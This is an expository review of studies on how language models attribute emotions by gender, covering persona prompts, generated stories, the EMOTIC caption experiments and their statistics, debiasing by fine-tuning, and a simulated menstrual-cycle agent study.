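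Nearly all of this work is in English. An exception is Sadhu and colleagues (2024), who tested models in Bangla. Kamruzzaman and colleagues cite that study as part of the evidence that the emotions a model attributes change with gender.

### Whether the instructions ask for a stereotype

A model told only that it is a woman has no other information about the person, so it may respond as if asked to portray a typical woman. In that case, the experiment measures how well the model can reproduce the stereotype, not whether it would apply it unprompted. Two of the three instructions encourage such a portrayal. One requires answers in "strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and another, quoted earlier, mentions the role's characteristics and attributes. The mildest only requires the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities" and does not mention feelings.

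In Llama2-13b, the one model for which Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues give separate results for each instruction, the gap remained under the mildest instruction, which suggests that the stronger wording did not cause it. With all three instructions, the model wrongly chose anger for many events when it answered as a man, and sadness when it answered as a woman. The paper is inconsistent about which instruction produced the recall figures, but this matters little because the pattern was the same under each. The stronger wording may still have widened the gap in the other four models.

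The models' explanations for their answers also count against the objection, because all those printed in the paper came from the mildest instruction. One event, "When I was insulted by a man", came from a man who had felt anger. Answering as a woman, Llama2-13b first said that it was a machine and couldn't experience emotions, then chose hurt. Answering as a man, it chose anger and explained that men are socialised to value strength and dominance. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gender, since an insult from a man may mean something different to a woman than to another man.

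In another case, the event was discovering that one had thought only of oneself, and GPT-4 chose surprise for both personas. Its explanation for the woman mentioned that society expects women to be nurturing, while its explanation for the man referred to values that "many strive to uphold". Counting emotion words would miss this difference. An explanation written after an answer does not reveal what caused the answer, but in these examples the models brought in ideas about gender even when they were asked only about knowledge and abilities.

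Any persona instruction draws attention to gender. Researchers can avoid this by asking for a piece of writing without giving the model an identity.

### Stories and messages written without a persona

In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 for short stories that a three-year-old could understand. Some prompts gave no further guidance, and others named one, two or six features to include, such as "caring", "aggressive", "over-emotional" or a bad ending. The prompts never mentioned gender. Masoudian and colleagues removed unfinished and poor stories, which left 148,082.

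The study measured gender by counting words from a list of 14,255 gendered terms, such as "he", "madame" and "Patrick". When the prompt gave GPT-4o no trait to include, about 72% of the gendered words in its stories were male. That share fell to about 61% when the prompt contained one trait that psychologists associate with women, and rose to about 76% when it contained one they associate with men.

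Masoudian and colleagues then checked how often individual stories followed the stereotype. A story about a masculine trait matched if it had a larger share of male words than the model's average story without a trait, and a story about a feminine trait matched if it had a smaller share. Overall, 60.1% of stories matched, compared with the 50% they expected by chance. The rate was 64.7% for GPT-4o. In the DeepSeek family, it rose with model size, from 51.3% in the smallest model to 58.3% and then 64.5%, much as the anger gap did in Llama 2.

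Only 51% of the stories for "over-emotional" matched the stereotype about women, although the rate was 68% for the largest DeepSeek model. The stories favoured women more often for "empathetic" (70%), "caring" (69%) and "sensitivity" (66%). For "emotionally suppressed", which psychologists associate with men, the stories matched the stereotype 60% of the time on average, but GPT-4o's rate was 89%. GPT-4o showed no similar preference for women in its "over-emotional" stories.

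This is only weak evidence that the models lack the stereotype of the over-emotional woman. The method counts gendered words across the whole story and doesn't identify which character has the trait. If an over-emotional boy runs to his mother and sisters, their names and pronouns could make the story count as female. Fifty per cent is also only a rough estimate of chance for a single trait. When no trait was given, most models wrote far more about males, and their stories may not fall equally on both sides of the average.

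Researchers can also avoid personas by asking a model to write for women or men. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) examined messages about climate change that models wrote for different audiences. When the theme was support for climate policy, Llama-3.3's messages for women contained more caring, sadness, remorse and grief than its messages for men, and a Mistral model's contained more love, sadness and grief. GPT-4o's messages for women contained more optimism, desire and gratitude, while its messages for men contained more approval.

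These results aren't a direct replication, because the models were choosing how to persuade women rather than guessing what a woman would feel. But they show that models can link women with sadness in ordinary writing tasks, even when they aren't told to act like a woman.

### Whether the pattern has weakened in newer models

In recent tests, models still attribute different emotions to female and male personas, but not all models now attribute more anger to men. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) examined how strongly models expected different personas to feel each emotion. Female personas had higher values for most emotions, while male personas more often expressed negative emotions such as anger. The higher values for women agree with some earlier research on people, but the study found that the models reflected real emotional patterns only loosely across the demographic groups studied.

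The newest study, *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026), tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano. The prompt said "Pretend you are", followed by an age, a race and a gender, and did not ask the models to follow the nature of an identity. As each of 12 personas, the models reacted to 300 false and 300 true news headlines by choosing one of three options on each of six scales, such as calm, neutral or angry, and fearless, neutral or fearful.

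A model's choice can depend on the order of the options, so AlDahoul and colleagues ran every prompt six times, once for each possible order, and kept a rating only when at least four runs agreed. They then calculated odds ratios to compare female personas with male ones. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If a male persona had a 50% chance of a positive rating, its odds would be 1. An odds ratio of 0.5 for women would then give a female persona odds of 0.5, or a 33% chance. A ratio below 1 means that female personas received more negative ratings than male personas.

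When the false headlines were not labelled as false, GPT-5.4 mini's ratios for women were significantly below 1 on all six scales. It portrayed women as unhappier, more fearful, more confused, more controlled and more mentally exhausted than men, but also angrier. The other three models showed a broadly similar pattern, with weaker or less consistent effects. On unlabelled true headlines, however, Nemotron portrayed women as less angry than men.

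The results also changed when the prompt stated whether the headline was true. When headlines were labeled true, GPT and Llama rated women more negatively on several scales and Nemotron rated them more positively. When headlines were labeled false, Claude portrayed women as happier and more protected than men. On its other four scales, Claude gave nearly the same rating to every persona, and no more than nine of the 300 headlines produced any difference. These ratings depended almost entirely on the headline, as Llama2-13b's answers about joy did on the event.

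Race had a more consistent effect than gender in this experiment. Of 84 significant differences between Black and white personas, 82 were more negative for the Black persona.

GPT-5.4 mini's attribution of more anger to women may not contradict the older finding, because the two experiments measured emotion differently. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues allowed only one main emotion, so a model that chose sadness for a woman could not also choose anger. AlDahoul and colleagues asked about each feeling separately, so a persona could be both unhappy and angry. A model might therefore rate women higher on anger in the second experiment and still choose sadness as a woman's main emotion in the first. The experiments also used different kinds of events, such as an argument with a friend in one and a false headline about a public figure in the other.

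The 2026 results show that at least one recent model can attribute more of every negative emotion, including anger, to a female persona than to a male one. This is closer to the broad belief that women are more emotional than to the specific pairing of angry men and sad women. But the results don't show that the older pattern has weakened.

AlDahoul and colleagues also chose small, inexpensive models, and larger models from the same companies may behave differently. No published study appears to have repeated the ISEAR comparison with the leading models of 2026. Herbert, Sun and colleagues tested a GPT-5 model in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), but they changed the gender of the person described instead of giving the model a persona.

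## Emotions that models read in a woman or a man, and four attempts to remove the difference

A model can apply a stereotype when it judges how someone else feels, even if it has not been given a persona. Herbert and colleagues tested this by giving six models a short description of a person and asking what that person felt. They then tried four ways of making one of the models ignore gender and concluded that only fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) worked, although they had found very little bias to remove.

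### One caption in three versions

The descriptions came from EMOTIC, a collection of photographs of people in everyday scenes. Paid online workers looked at each person and chose from 26 labels for what he or she seemed to feel (Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020, *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset*). The labels include "anger", "sadness" and "engagement". "Pain" refers to physical suffering and "suffering" to emotional pain.

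The models received program-generated captions of the photographs, not the photographs themselves. Each caption described who the person was, what they were doing, where and how. One caption, from *Contextual Emotion Recognition using Large Vision Language Models* (2024), describes a girl grooming a dog in a pet store and adds that she "is displaying affection with friends or loved ones".

Herbert and colleagues took 1,000 of these captions and made a female, a male and a neutral version of each, for example by changing "boy" to "girl" or "adult". They asked six models to pick the emotions the person was most likely to feel, with no limit on the number. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), DeepSeek's chat model, Mistral-7B, and TinyLLaMA (1.1 billion parameters).

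### An equal split as the standard

Herbert and colleagues call a model unbiased if it predicts each label equally often for women and men. They chose this standard because no one knows how often women and men feel each emotion. They present it as a way to measure models, not as a claim about people.

The standard assumes that, in a given scene, a person's gender gives no further information about their feelings. That is reasonable for someone grooming a dog, but less so for someone walking home alone at night, which may frighten more women than men. Herbert and colleagues accept that a model could be right to use gender if women and men express emotions differently, and say they have no data to settle the question.

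An equal split also doesn't require correct answers, so a model that answered "happiness" to every caption would pass. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) instead compared programs' answers with what people said they felt. The researchers analysed 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network whose users tag each post with their mood, and counted how often programs classified a negative post as positive or the reverse. The error rate was significantly higher for men in 43 of 45 combinations of program and emotion, and significantly higher for women in none. The language models, which the researchers analysed separately, also made more errors about men.

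None of these programs was given the writer's gender. A model can therefore give the same answer whenever someone swaps "man" for "woman" and still interpret one gender's writing less accurately than the other's.

### Four significant results in 155 tests

For each model and label, Herbert and colleagues used a chi-square test to compare the counts for women and men with the counts expected if gender made no difference. The table shows how many labels each model gave in total and which labels differed significantly between women and men.

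| Model | Labels for women | Labels for men | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4,737 | 4,734 | doubt/confusion |
| GPT-5 mini | 4,610 | 4,553 | none |
| DeepSeek | 3,820 | 3,759 | none |
| TinyLLaMA | 12,356 | 12,531 | none |
| Llama 3.3 | 5,869 | 5,843 | anticipation, sensitivity |
| Mistral-7B | 3,008 | 2,920 | pleasure |

None of the four differences involves anger or sadness. The one closest to a stereotype is in "sensitivity", which EMOTIC defines as feeling wounded, delicate or vulnerable, but the test results don't show whether Llama assigned that label more often to women or to men.

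These findings may also be noise because of multiple testing. At the usual 5% level, a test gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no real difference, so 26 tests on one model would produce 1.3 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%. Herbert and colleagues ran 26 tests on each of the six models, except DeepSeek, which had 25 because it never used "sensitivity". Of these 155 tests, four were significant, fewer than the nearly eight expected by chance alone.

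The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 26 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.0019. The strongest of the four results, Llama's "anticipation", has a p-value of about 0.004, so none of the four meets this limit.

As AlDahoul and colleagues point out about their own persona experiment, a non-significant result shows only that a test detected no difference. It doesn't show that the models treat women and men alike. To show that two groups are equal, researchers have to decide in advance how small a difference would be negligible, then test whether the real difference is smaller than that.

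The test here was also poor at detecting differences in rare labels. If Mistral had labeled women with "anger" 20 times, it would have had to label men with it about 36 times for the difference to be significant. Anger probably was rare, because EMOTIC contains more positive emotions than negative ones. The persona study described above used arguments and insults, which give a model more chances to choose between anger and sadness. Many captions also state how the person is behaving, which leaves less room for a stereotype to affect the label.

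A model may also look neutral on one task and not on another. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025), four models answered knowledge questions under different personas, such as "female" or "migrant". Only five of the 720 comparisons between personas were significant, and two remained so after correction. But when the researchers asked for advice on what salary to request, the models often suggested substantially lower figures to women than to men.

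### Why paired captions need a paired test

Every caption about a woman in this experiment has a twin about a man. The chi-square test ignores this and treats the two sets of answers as if they came from unrelated captions. For a given label, let a be the number of times the model gave it to women and b the number of times it gave women any other label. Let c and d be the same numbers for men, and n the total of all four. The formula is:

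χ² = n(|ad − bc| − n/2)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If Mistral gave "sadness" to 130 of the women and 110 of the men, χ² would be about 1.0 with the totals in the table, far from significant.

McNemar's test uses the pairs. It counts only the captions where the two versions got different answers, because the others contain no information about a difference. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which uses it to compare models, gives this formula:

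χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of captions where only the woman got the label, and c is the number where only the man did. Suppose 105 captions got "sadness" in both versions, 25 only for the woman and 5 only for the man. The totals are still 130 and 110, but χ² is now 19² / 30, or about 12.0, which is strong evidence of a difference. If instead 100 captions got the label only for the woman and 80 only for the man, the totals could be the same, but χ² would be only 2.0.

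Herbert and colleagues used a test that ignores the pairing of answers, which usually makes a test too cautious when the paired answers are similar. They could therefore have missed small but consistent differences, and this may also be why they found fewer significant results than chance would suggest. Readers can't run the paired test themselves because the paper gives totals but not the number of captions on which the answers changed.

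The formula also can't detect a model that attributes a little more of everything to women, because it compares each label's share of all the labels for each gender. In the table, five of the six models gave women more labels. This is at most a hint of the belief that women are more emotional, since the largest gap was only 3% and the labels include states such as "engagement" that are hardly emotional.

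Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 programs that rated the strength of an emotion from 0 to 1. They used a paired test to compare 1,584 pairs of scores for sentences such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". Even after a Bonferroni correction for 438 tests, at least three quarters of the programs consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one gender.

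The differences were small, averaging no more than 0.03, and did not always follow the stereotype. For anger, 21 programs gave higher scores to sentences about women and 13 to sentences about men. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad used only the 44 pairs without an emotion word, just 3 of the 46 anger programs gave significantly different scores to sentences about women and men. The average gaps were about as large as before, but with so few pairs, most could not be distinguished from chance.

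### Four remedies for Mistral

Herbert and colleagues tried their remedies on Mistral-7B, whose answers for women and men had differed on one label. The first remedy added the sentence "Disregard any gender bias you have" to the prompt. The second added two examples, a woman and a man who each wiped their eyes and smiled at a photograph, both labeled with the same six emotions. The third asked the model to explain its reasoning before answering, and its prompt included a worked example about the woman but not the man.

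The fourth attempt was fine-tuning on gender-swapped pairs, a method known as counterfactual data augmentation. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025), which applies the method to Maltese language models, credits it to Lu and colleagues (2018). Herbert and colleagues took 100 captions that were not in the test, wrote female, male and neutral versions of each, and trained the model to give all three the labels people had chosen for the original photograph.

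They also tried adding a step before the training on labels, to stop the model from linking particular emotions to one gender. They showed the model a caption with its emotions, asked whether the person was male or female, and penalised it unless it gave "man" and "woman" a probability of 0.5 each. If it gave them 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the penalty would be 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

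| Method | Labels per caption about a woman | Labels that differed significantly |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 3.0 | 1 (pleasure) |
| Instruction | 3.2 | 1 (pleasure) |
| Examples | 5.2 | 5 (aversion, fatigue, happiness, esteem, sensitivity) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 8.7 | 1 (happiness) |
| Fine-tuning | 20.9 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning with the extra step | 20.1 | 0 |

Herbert and colleagues conclude from these figures that a meaningful reduction in bias requires training. But fine-tuning only reduced the number of significant labels from one to none, and chance alone would produce 1.3 on average. If the original difference was noise and fine-tuning changed nothing, 26 independent tests would still have about a 26% chance of finding no significant labels. The results also don't show that the instruction and the reasoning failed, because there may have been no bias for them to remove.

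The clearest change in the table is that the examples seem to have made the gender differences worse. Five or more false positives in 26 tests would occur less than 1% of the time if the tests were independent, but they aren't, because emotions overlap. None of the five differences remains significant after a Bonferroni correction.

The fine-tuned models also passed because they gave nearly every label to everyone, which has little to do with fairness. They gave each caption about 21 of the 26 possible labels, assuming they did not repeat any, and never used "anger". Labelling this way gives women and men equal results, but the answers are useless. Herbert and colleagues did not compare the answers with the labels people had chosen, so they did not measure how much accuracy the models lost in training.

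These figures come from the paper's January 2026 workshop version. Another version describes a model fine-tuned with different settings, which did use "anger" and also showed no significant differences. That is better evidence that fine-tuning can produce equal answers without such long lists, but the original model had only one doubtful difference to remove.

A fairer test would start with a model that has a large, well-established bias and measure accuracy before and after. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) measured accuracy before and after in a different classification task. Adding a gender-swapped copy of each training sentence narrowed the accuracy gap between sentences about men and women to 0.7 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell slightly, to 95.6%. These figures are only approximate, because the overall accuracy equals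 the accuracy for women when it should lie between those for women and men.

### Models trained on captions of women only or men only

The researchers also fine-tuned one copy of Mistral on captions about women and another on captions about men, using 200 randomly selected examples. They then gave both copies the same 1,000 captions that didn't indicate gender, such as "This person is an adult who…", so any difference between the copies had to come from their training.

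The copy trained on women predicted "suffering" 79 times and "pain" 51 times, compared with 20 and 17 times for the copy trained on men. The copy trained on women also predicted fatigue, confusion, surprise and sympathy more often. The counts differed significantly for 14 of the 26 labels, and for 10 after a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons.

But the pattern doesn't match the usual stereotypes. The copy trained on men predicted more fear (59 against 23) and more "disquietment", which covers worry and anxiety (188 against 76). It also predicted "sensitivity" about twice as often. The copies did not differ significantly on anger or sadness.

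The researchers suggest two explanations. A random sample of 200 examples may contain an uneven mix of emotions, or Mistral may have an underlying bias that so little training can't shift. Uneven sampling seems more likely to explain the gap in pain, because the two copies learned from different photographs. A label as rare as "pain" may appear only a few times in 200 examples, so a handful of hospital scenes could make a large difference. Researchers could test this by training several copies on different samples of women's captions and seeing how much they differ.

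If the gap does reflect gender, it could come from the people in the photographs or from the workers who labelled the photographs. The workers could see whether each person was a woman or a man, as could the viewers who saw fear in a baby girl and anger in a baby boy. The workers also often disagreed with each other, and Kosti and colleagues put their average agreement at about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

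The researchers also point out that a copy trained on one gender might appear unbiased, because it gives similar answers to female, male and neutral captions, while applying what it learned about that gender to everyone. Fine-tuning on swapped pairs carries a similar risk, because each label comes from a photograph of a real woman or man and the swap copies it to the other gender. Two thirds of the people in EMOTIC are men, so a random sample of its captions would mostly teach a model to read women's feelings the way the workers read men's.

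## An AI agent given a simulated menstrual cycle

In the persona experiments described so far, researchers told a model only that it was a woman or a man. In *Every 28 Days the AI Dreams of Soft Skin and Burning Stars*, Levinson and Agostino (2025) gave models characters whose hormones follow a simulated menstrual cycle. The texts that described these characters contained the most sad words during menstruation and the most happy words around ovulation. This pattern resembles a stereotype, but it may come partly from the researchers' instructions, because Levinson and Agostino designed each text to convey a mood.

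Levinson and Agostino submitted the work to the Creative AI track of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They wanted to see what models have learned about gender and biology, and to help with the frame problem, the old AI problem of how a system can decide what matters in a situation without checking every fact it has. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa has suggested that emotions do this for people by directing their attention, and the researchers proposed that simulated hormones could do it for a model.

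### From hormone levels to a system prompt

The experiment simulates hormones with a program that calculates their levels for each day of a 28-day cycle. Levinson and Agostino found no widely accepted formulas for these levels, so they wrote their own periodic functions, whose values repeat after a fixed time. The functions cover oestrogen, progesterone, testosterone, the stress hormone cortisol, two hormones that control ovulation, and body temperature.

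The paper doesn't include the functions, but a simple one would look like this:

level on day d = average + height × cos(2π(d − peak day) / 28) + noise

Suppose the average is 100, the height is 50 and the peak falls on day 14. Before noise is added, the level is 150 on day 14, 100 on day 21 and 50 on day 28. The noise is a random number, usually close to zero, that gives two characters on the same day slightly different levels. Real oestrogen levels need a more complicated formula because they peak shortly before ovulation and are high again about a week after it.

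The researchers then used each set of levels to produce a system prompt that put a model in the position of a person with those levels. To make the person's stream of thought more realistic, they added details such as being at a hardware store in Argentina.

It isn't entirely clear who wrote the prompts. Levinson and Agostino describe generating them "for" a list of models that includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. These models probably wrote the prompts themselves. A mostly different set of models used the prompts later, and the researchers treat the wording as evidence of what models have learned, which it wouldn't be if it came from a fixed template.

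The researchers made a second set of prompts from the circadian cycle, the 24-hour rhythm of sleep and waking. It serves as a comparison because both women and men have it. The researchers analysed the wording of both sets and, separately, gave the prompts to models that were answering test questions.

The findings about emotion therefore describe the prompts, which assign a role, and not how an agent (here, a model acting under such a prompt) later behaved. They also aren't reports of a model's own feelings, because the hormone levels were only used to write a text about a character and no one asked a model how it felt.

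### Sad words during menstruation and happy words at ovulation

Levinson and Agostino divided the cycle into menstrual, follicular, ovulatory and luteal phases. For each prompt, they calculated the proportion of words associated with each of five emotions, using a list called the NRC Emotion Lexicon. This method ignores context, so "I'm not sad" would count toward sadness.

To compare the phases, they used an analysis of variance, which calculates:

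F = variation between the phase averages / variation between prompts in the same phase

The calculation adjusts both parts for the number of phases and prompts, so F is about 1 when the phase makes no difference. F was 9.07 (p < 0.0001) for sad words, which were most common in the menstrual phase, and 5.02 (p = 0.0019) for happy words, which were most common in the ovulatory phase. Chance alone would rarely produce values this high.

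They also used a score called TF-IDF to look for the words that best distinguished each phase. In its basic form, the score is the number of times a word appears in one text multiplied by ln(N/m), where N is the number of texts and m is the number that contain the word. If "tired" appeared 10 times in the luteal prompts and never in the other three phases, it would score 10 × ln(4/1), or 13.9. A word that appeared in all four phases would score zero.

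The distinctive words included "heavy" and "silence" for the menstrual phase, "buzzing" and "ready" for the ovulatory phase, and "fatigue" and "tired" for the luteal phase. Levinson and Agostino think the luteal words directly reflect a common stereotype. But single words are hard to interpret, since "heavy" in a menstrual prompt could describe a mood, the bleeding or the weight of an object.

The mood of the 24-hour prompts rose and fell in a similar way. Happy words were most common in the morning (p = 0.019), and sad and fearful words became more common at night (p < 0.002). Men also have a 24-hour cycle, so a mood that changes with the phase of a cycle isn't enough to show that a model stereotypes women.

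### How large the differences are

The researchers used the correlation coefficient r to test whether the wording changed with hormone levels. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two quantities have no straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. The table shows the three hormone correlations they report.

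| Simulated hormone | Feature of the prompt | r | p | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen | Female-coded language | −0.076 | 0.021 | 0.58% |
| Oestrogen | Complexity of the words | 0.069 | 0.037 | 0.48% |
| Cortisol | Share of sad words | 0.081 | 0.013 | 0.66% |

Simulated oestrogen accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in how "female" the prompts sounded. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the prompt with more oestrogen in a randomly chosen pair would sound less female about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

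A relationship this weak can be statistically significant because there were many prompts. The paper doesn't give their number, but a correlation of −0.076 with a p-value of 0.021 implies about 920, and the other two rows imply nearly the same. This makes it possible to estimate how much the phase mattered for emotion words. The share of the variation it accounts for is:

3F / (3F + n − 4)

Here 3 is the number of phases minus one, and n is the number of prompts. For sad words, the result is 27.2 / (27.2 + 916), or 2.9%. For happy words it is 1.6%. The menstrual prompts contained more sad words on average, but the phase explains very little of the variation between prompts. The setting, the model that wrote the prompt and chance presumably explain most of the rest.

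Even these figures may overstate the strength of the evidence. About a dozen models seem to have written the 920 prompts, and texts by the same model tend to be alike, so the prompts contain less information than 920 independent texts would.

Multiple testing is a problem for the correlations too. If the researchers compared all seven simulated signals with all eight text features they describe, they ran 56 tests and could expect about three significant results by chance. They report three significant correlations and don't say how many tests they ran. The result for sad words is less likely to be due to chance, since a p-value below 0.0001 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 500 tests.

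The score for female-coded language has its own weakness, which is that it comes from a poorly documented classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Its Hugging Face page, *Gender-Classification*, describes the training data as "an unknown dataset", lists no intended uses, and reports 100% accuracy after the first of five rounds of training. No program could identify gender that reliably from ordinary prose, so the classifier was probably trained on a much easier task, such as recognising first names. There is little reason to trust its scores for a passage of someone's thoughts in a hardware store.

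The classifier rated the menstrual prompts as more female than the 24-hour ones, but it may only have been responding to words such as "period" and "cramps". This could also explain the negative correlation with oestrogen, which is low during bleeding, when a prompt is most likely to mention menstruation. Levinson and Agostino describe the relationship as non-trivial, but they could test the simpler explanation by deleting those words and scoring the prompts again.

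### What the writing models knew

Levinson and Agostino write that each prompt "was designed to convey a specific emotional tone" that matched the hormone levels. If a researcher asks a model for a melancholy paragraph and it uses melancholy words, this shows only that the model can follow instructions. The paper doesn't include the writing models' instructions, a complete prompt, or a link to the experiment's code, so readers can't tell what the models were told, and they need to know that to interpret the result.

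| Information given to the writing model | What more sad words during menstruation would show |
|---|---|
| An instruction to sound sad | The model follows instructions, and any stereotype is the researchers' own |
| The name of the phase, but no mood | The model associates menstruation with sadness |
| Hormone levels, but no phase or mood | The model associates those levels with sadness, perhaps because it recognises the menstrual phase |

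The phrase "designed to convey" suggests that someone chose the tone in advance. But a model may have chosen it after seeing the hormone levels, in which case the choice would reflect the model's own associations. The phase of the cycle accounted for only about 3% of the variation in sad words. This is slight evidence against explicit instructions to write sadly, which would normally change a text a good deal. However, the instructions may have been vague, or the word list may have missed most of the difference.

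The size of the hormone numbers alone could produce the same pattern. Oestrogen and progesterone are both low when bleeding begins, while oestrogen and testosterone are high around ovulation. A model that wrote sadder text when given low numbers and happier text when given high ones would make its characters sad during menstruation and happy at ovulation, even if it had learned nothing about the menstrual cycle.

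The researchers describe the system as having "learned" to associate the luteal phase with tiredness. They didn't train any of the models in this experiment, so the association came either from the models' earlier training or from the instructions, and the experiment can't show which.

### The simulated cycle and women's daily records

If the sadness did come from the models, it would have some basis in fact, because women whose mood changes with their cycle usually feel worst just before and during bleeding. Pletzer, Hausinger and colleagues (2026), in *Menstrual cycle variations in stress vulnerability and sociability relate to mental health*, followed 68 healthy women for 75 days and found this pattern in a score that combined depression, anxiety, changeable mood and irritability. On a scale from 1 to 6, the score averaged 1.93 from three days before bleeding through its second day, and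 1.78 around ovulation. The difference was real but small, and the women varied widely.

The peak in happiness at ovulation has less support. Positive feelings in the same study averaged 2.80 out of 5 around ovulation and 2.76 around menstruation, and the statistical analysis favoured no change over the cycle by more than ten to one. But Pletzer and colleagues cite earlier research that found more positive feelings around ovulation, so the question remains open.

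Levinson and Agostino cite *28 days later*, a diary study by Doornweerd and Gerritsen (2025), for their account of how hormones affect energy and agitation. In the study, 22 people with natural cycles rated how they felt every morning for 28 days. Cycle phase significantly predicted only their appetite and how attractive they felt. It did not predict happiness or energy, although a study of 22 people could easily miss a small effect.

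The evidence on luteal tiredness is mixed. Doornweerd and Gerritsen list fatigue among common premenstrual symptoms, and their participants had less energy when progesterone was high in the luteal phase. Yet average energy seemed higher late in that phase and lower around menstruation. Levinson and Agostino, citing research from 1941, describe bursts of energy before menstruation. If they had based the luteal mood on that description, the prompts should have sounded energetic. The words "fatigue" and "tired" are therefore weak evidence that the writing models added their own associations.

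Dividing the cycle into four phases also makes the timing hard to compare. The luteal phase lasts about two weeks, so its average combines the days just before bleeding with calmer days after ovulation. If a model portrayed every woman as miserable for the three days before her period, the average for the luteal phase might still be only slightly sad. The stereotype of the premenstrual woman is also that she is irritable, and the researchers report no result for anger.

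### Test scores under the simulated cycle

Levinson and Agostino also tested whether the assigned roles changed how well models performed. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, questions from four standard benchmarks: SQuAD (reading comprehension), MMLU (academic knowledge), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a description) and AI2 ARC (school science). Each model answered under a menstrual prompt, a 24-hour prompt and the neutral prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Another model then scored each answer from 0 to 1.

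Average scores were slightly lower in the menstrual phase and generally peaked near ovulation. With the 24-hour prompts, scores fell from morning to night. None of these trends was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.11). The researchers nevertheless describe the variations in the abstract as "subtle but consistent" and in line with biological expectations. They give a better summary in the caption to their chart, where they describe performance as stable under all conditions and attribute most of the variation to the difficulty of the tests.

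The argument for a real effect is that similar trends appeared in different contexts, but chance often produces tidy patterns. If the four phases' scores were ranked at random, the menstrual phase would score lowest and the ovulatory phase highest one time in twelve. The researchers also observe that scores on difficult tests often peaked at medium hormone levels, as they would if bodies worked best within a moderate range. But they divided the levels into five groups, so a random peak would fall in one of the middle three 60% of the time.

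There is also no well-supported biological pattern that the menstrual scores should match. Levinson and Agostino cite *Menstrual cycle effects on cognitive performance* (Jang, Zhang and Elfenbein, 2025), which combined results from 102 articles with 3,943 participants and found no robust change across the cycle in abilities such as attention, creativity or verbal skill. Yet in a US survey by the tampon maker Tampax, which Jang and colleagues mention, 35% of respondents said that menstruation affects a woman's ability to think. If the agents had done clearly worse in their menstrual phase, they would have been reproducing this belief rather than simulating women accurately.

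The experiment was not well suited to detecting such an effect. The strongest models often got nearly everything right on the easier tests, so there was little variation to explain. The small model Llama 3.2 did worse with the hormonal prompts than with the neutral one, but any long account of someone's thoughts might distract a small model. The hormonal prompts' better results on AI2 ARC and SQuAD also mean little, because those prompts differed from the neutral one in more than hormones. A fairer comparison would use a prompt of the same length about the same hardware store, without the hormones.

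The scores also reveal little about the frame problem, because a short exam question leaves little doubt about what is relevant.

### Experiments that could separate stereotype from instruction

A better experiment would use instructions that don't mention mood, and researchers would publish the exact wording. They could ask models to write a character's thoughts on a particular day, then vary one piece of information at a time.

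In a real body, hormone levels and cycle phases change together, but a program can combine them in any way. Suppose some characters have low hormone levels and others have high ones, and the instructions describe half of each group as menstruating and half as ovulating. The table shows invented results for the percentage of sad words.

| Hormone levels | Described as menstruating | Described as ovulating |
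|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| High | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The average changes by 1.6 percentage points (3.8 minus 2.2) when the description changes, but by only 0.4 (3.2 minus 2.8) when the hormone levels change. These results would mean the models were responding mainly to the word "menstruating".

Even if the levels mattered more, the models might be responding to low numbers rather than to hormones. Researchers could test this by removing the descriptions and replacing the hormones' names with codes such as "signal A". If the characters were still sad when the signals were low, the pattern would not depend on beliefs about women.

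A made-up cycle would show how models write about cycles in general. Researchers could invent a hormone that rises and falls every 28 days in everyone, give its phases neutral names and describe it to the models as plainly as they describe oestrogen. If the characters were just as sad at its lowest point as in the menstrual prompts, that sadness would not be specific to menstruation. Levinson and Agostino's 24-hour prompts partly provide this comparison, but night and morning have strong emotional associations.

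Researchers could also use the invented hormone for a clean gender swap test, giving a woman and a man identical levels to see whether the models portray her as more emotional. Giving a man a menstrual cycle would be less informative, because a model might make the cycle the point of the story or treat the man as transgender. Researchers could instead give him a real rhythm, such as the daily rise and fall of testosterone, and see whether the models emphasize it as much as they emphasize a woman's cycle.

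All these tests draw attention to hormones, but a more realistic one would mention the cycle only in passing. For example, a researcher could ask a model for a scene in which a woman complains to a supplier about a late delivery, and include the date of her last period among a dozen facts from her calendar. If the model attributed her anger to her cycle, it would be applying the stereotype without being prompted to.

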